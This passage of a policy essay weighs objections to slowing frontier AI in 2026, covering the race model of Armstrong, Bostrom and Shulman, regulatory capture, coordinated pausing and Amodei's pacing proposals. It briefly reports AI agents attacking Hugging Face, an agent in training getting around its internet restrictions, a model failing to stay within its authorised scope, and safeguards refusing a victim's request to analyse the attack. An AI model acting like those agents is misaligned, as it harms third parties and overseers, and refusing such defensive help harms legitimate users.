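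The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than the fact that the company made it. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let the federal testing centre block a release, so it would place only a modest burden on OpenAI. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block releases, training and even internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection from regulation would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

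Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that some of the rules would have much effect. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. Keeping two documents may be legal, but a regulator who reads only the first learns little about how the company makes decisions.

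The best reply to the capture objection is that frontier laboratories already largely decide for themselves how to manage the risks, as Lehane notes, so even an imperfect public standard could reduce their power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) partly agrees. He thinks an unregulated race among a few companies will produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

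The reply works only if someone other than the companies can draft and check the rules. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for researchers. Both take years to build, so preparing early reduces capture as well as delay. Officials who have four months to act will be tempted to use whatever text a company sends them. Lawmakers can partly avoid this by copying text from existing laws that has already been through public debate, as the June federal draft did with SB 53.

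### The race argument

A developer with a lead can use it to take more safety precautions or to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models this choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

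A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That gives the follower an expected value of almost s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). It will cut corners to win whenever

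s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The safest choice that still wins the race for the leader is therefore

s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster (author's arithmetic). A lead of 0.25 means that the leader is ahead by a quarter of the delay that complete safety would cause, for example three months out of twelve.

| Lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
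|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, AI is safer when the leader has a long lead or doesn't fear its rival. Additional teams can increase the danger, which supports the case for concentration. But having few companies isn't enough if the top two are almost level, as the leading American developers often are.

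"Racing to the Precipice" finds that information can increase the danger of an AI race, because teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. An evaluator who works inside several companies, as METR does, should therefore be careful not to reveal one company's progress to another, although public benchmarks already reveal a lot of it.

#### Did companies behave this way in 2026?

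Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the model well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that a new version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the pledge, and that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model's terms, it would give up speed for safety only when Δ was large.

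Later that year, companies did stop some of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

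These pauses count against a strong version of the race argument, which holds that no company would ever stop while a rival was close. However, most followed failures by the company's own models, when continuing could have led to more break-ins and lawsuits, so OpenAI's pauses were partly in its own interest. Shelving a release also costs a company revenue but doesn't necessarily slow its research, since it can still use the model internally.

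Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be risking half its lead (author's arithmetic).

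But Leicht and Karpf both considered Anthropic the leader by then, so its pause is what the model and its own February policy would lead one to expect. Anthropic also describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The events of 2026 suggest that a leader will spend weeks of its lead on safety, but they are not evidence that it would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

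#### Rules for both sides of the race

A law that binds every competitor is the best reply to the race argument. Suppose that the lead is 0.25 and e is 1. Without a rule, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 and still win, so the probability of disaster is 75%. If a law made both teams choose at least 0.5, the leader could choose 0.75 and still win, and the probability of disaster would fall to 25% (author's arithmetic). The race is therefore a reason to regulate, because a company can be more careful without losing if its rivals must be careful too.

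This fails if the law doesn't reach the follower. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the size of the gap, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about the prize. Both players pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to close the gap.

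The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes Subversion, since he wants America to slow down while chip controls hold China back. According to its account of the preprint, Subversion ends when the follower sees a catastrophe as worse than it did before, rather than when it has fewer chips. If so, evidence about runaway agents could slow Chinese developers more than another export rule would. But two-player models leave out Moonshot's many customers and rivals, and chip controls can lengthen the lead even if they don't change how Chinese developers see a catastrophe.

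### Who keeps the technology?

Leicht's objection would apply even to well-written safety rules that every company obeyed. He expects the American government to restrict frontier AI step by step, each time for a good reason, until a few companies and security agencies control it.

In his account, this begins without any law, when the administration asks developers to involve it in security decisions and they agree because they fear something worse. He reports that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay releasing its GPT-5.6 models. He thinks that after the export control order against Fable 5, no sensible developer will risk releasing a frontier model without asking the government first.

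The June executive order adds to this pressure because officials who see a model early can delay it by taking longer to evaluate it, without formally forbidding it. Once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make the decisions.

Earlier monopolies on powerful technologies usually ended, but Leicht warns that a monopoly on advanced AI might not. A government could use the most advanced AI to monitor chips and rival developers, and so prevent the diffusion that would otherwise end its advantage. This is a serious problem for the governance window argument, because its supporters may welcome the same measures as a way to buy time.

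Restrictions on frontier models can also shut out victims of an attack as well as potential attackers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 against them because safeguards on the frontier models had blocked its requests for help in analysing the attack, the Manhattan Institute reports.

Leicht considers the security risks real and some restriction inevitable, but he wants to divide the resulting power among more institutions. He thinks civilian agencies should keep a role alongside intelligence agencies. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, such as the FRONTIER Act, because legislatures that act in a crisis tend to hand power to the executive, as Congress did with the PATRIOT Act. His other proposals are to protect whistleblowers and to make outside evaluators so good at testing models that the government has no reason to move the work into secret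 agencies.

This is the strongest reply, though it depends on officials accepting limits on their own power. Leicht admits that his measures wouldn't stop a determined government. A supporter of the governance window could add that restrictions should expire once open-weight models have the same capability, since the restrictions would then mostly inconvenience honest users. Expiry would not prevent abuse during the window, but it would make it harder to turn a temporary emergency into a permanent arrangement.

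### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals are meant to let developers slow down without falling behind competitors. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests a procedure that starts when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models. Other developers are told the result and pause similar work. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold.

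They considered four ways to organise this:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Companies can ignore it |
| Agreement between developers | The developers, through contractual penalties | It may break antitrust law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
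| Legal requirement | A regulator that can fine companies | Lawmakers have to pass it |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and realistic, but they could name only one organisation able to do this, ARC Evals (now METR). The arrangement now partly exists. METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't order either company to stop because of what it finds at the other.

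A company that is behind in AI development might try to trigger a pause so it can catch up. A fixed danger threshold for pausing would make this harder, but that leaves open where to set it.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to any agreement between the companies. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, competitors who agree to develop their products more slowly may be illegally restricting output, and existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei has asked for a waiver so that rival laboratories can discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A legal duty on each company would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

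#### Amodei's plan

Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that today's models are worth studying and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common standards and limits on progress among democratic countries, and trying to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

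In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. The most original is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Once a company had a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build successors, except for safety work. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

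The wait would delay a company less than it appears to, because its researchers could continue with their older models. If the new model doubled their speed, 90 days without it would set them back by 45 days (author's arithmetic). That is still a large part of a four-month lead, and the delay would recur with each major model. Enforcement would also be difficult. The New Indian Express notes that the arms control treaties Amodei cites limited missiles, which satellites could count, while nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. This part of his plan most needs evaluators inside the companies.

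Others consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build such AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

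The governments whose help Amodei needs were unenthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

#### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause.

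The statement supports the race argument because its signatories, who are in the race themselves, write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signatories agree on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the laboratories designed a voluntary system before the government stepped in. That would be quicker, but it would also let the companies write their own rules.

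### Proposals to open the models

Two other proposals would use publication to weaken the largest developers. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, laboratories would get the antitrust protection they want to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

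Any company with servers could then offer these models, and competition would push prices towards the cost of computing. This would partly address the worry that safety cooperation is a cover for a cartel. A release schedule could also help regulators, who would know when a capability was due to become public and could work towards that date.

Choosing which models to publish is difficult. American models would have to be better than Chinese ones to displace them, and a better model may have dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models are good enough, safe enough and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The release schedule would sometimes slip if evaluators could stop a release; otherwise, each governance window would end on a set date, whether or not anyone was ready.

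In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a much simpler, one-sentence law that would require a company to publish a model's parameters the same day it offers the model to the public. He argues that every other kind of regulation ends in capture, because only the frontier laboratories know enough to write it and only they can afford to comply as it grows more complex.

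Gold expects it to slow frontier development, probably because competitors could sell access to a new model without having paid to train it, which would give investors less reason to fund the next one. But everyone would have each public model's capabilities from the first day, with no monitoring and no way to withdraw the model. The governance window for those capabilities would therefore end when the company released the model.

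Gold exempts internal models, which would give companies a new reason to keep their best models for their own research and sell the products those models helped to create. The most powerful systems might then be even more concentrated than they are now, and harder for outsiders to study. Gold would let governments see unreleased models, which helps with safety but brings back Leicht's problem.

### Which objections defeat the argument?

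The race argument refutes any version of the governance window argument that relies on voluntary restraint. Companies paused in 2026, but only briefly, and Anthropic had already said it might not pause without a lead. The race argument strengthens the case for binding rules, provided they cover the followers who matter. If a foreign developer is a few weeks behind and equally dangerous, slowing the leader mainly changes who gets the next capability first.

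Regulatory capture would defeat the argument if the rules only protected the companies and left the danger unchanged, because premise 3 requires standards that change what developers do. A regulator that has never told a large developer to change its plans has probably had little effect. The record of 2026 doesn't show that such capture is inevitable, but it does give reasons to distrust particular rules, such as evaluations that can't block a release or reports that nobody checks against a company's real policy.

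Concentration of power is different, because all four premises could be true and the result could still be bad. A lead that never ended would give regulators all the time they wanted, but it would also leave one company or agency with capabilities that nobody else could match. Leicht's objection therefore limits what governments should do to gain time. Governments have a good case for using an existing lead, but a much weaker one for prolonging it through secret or open-ended measures.
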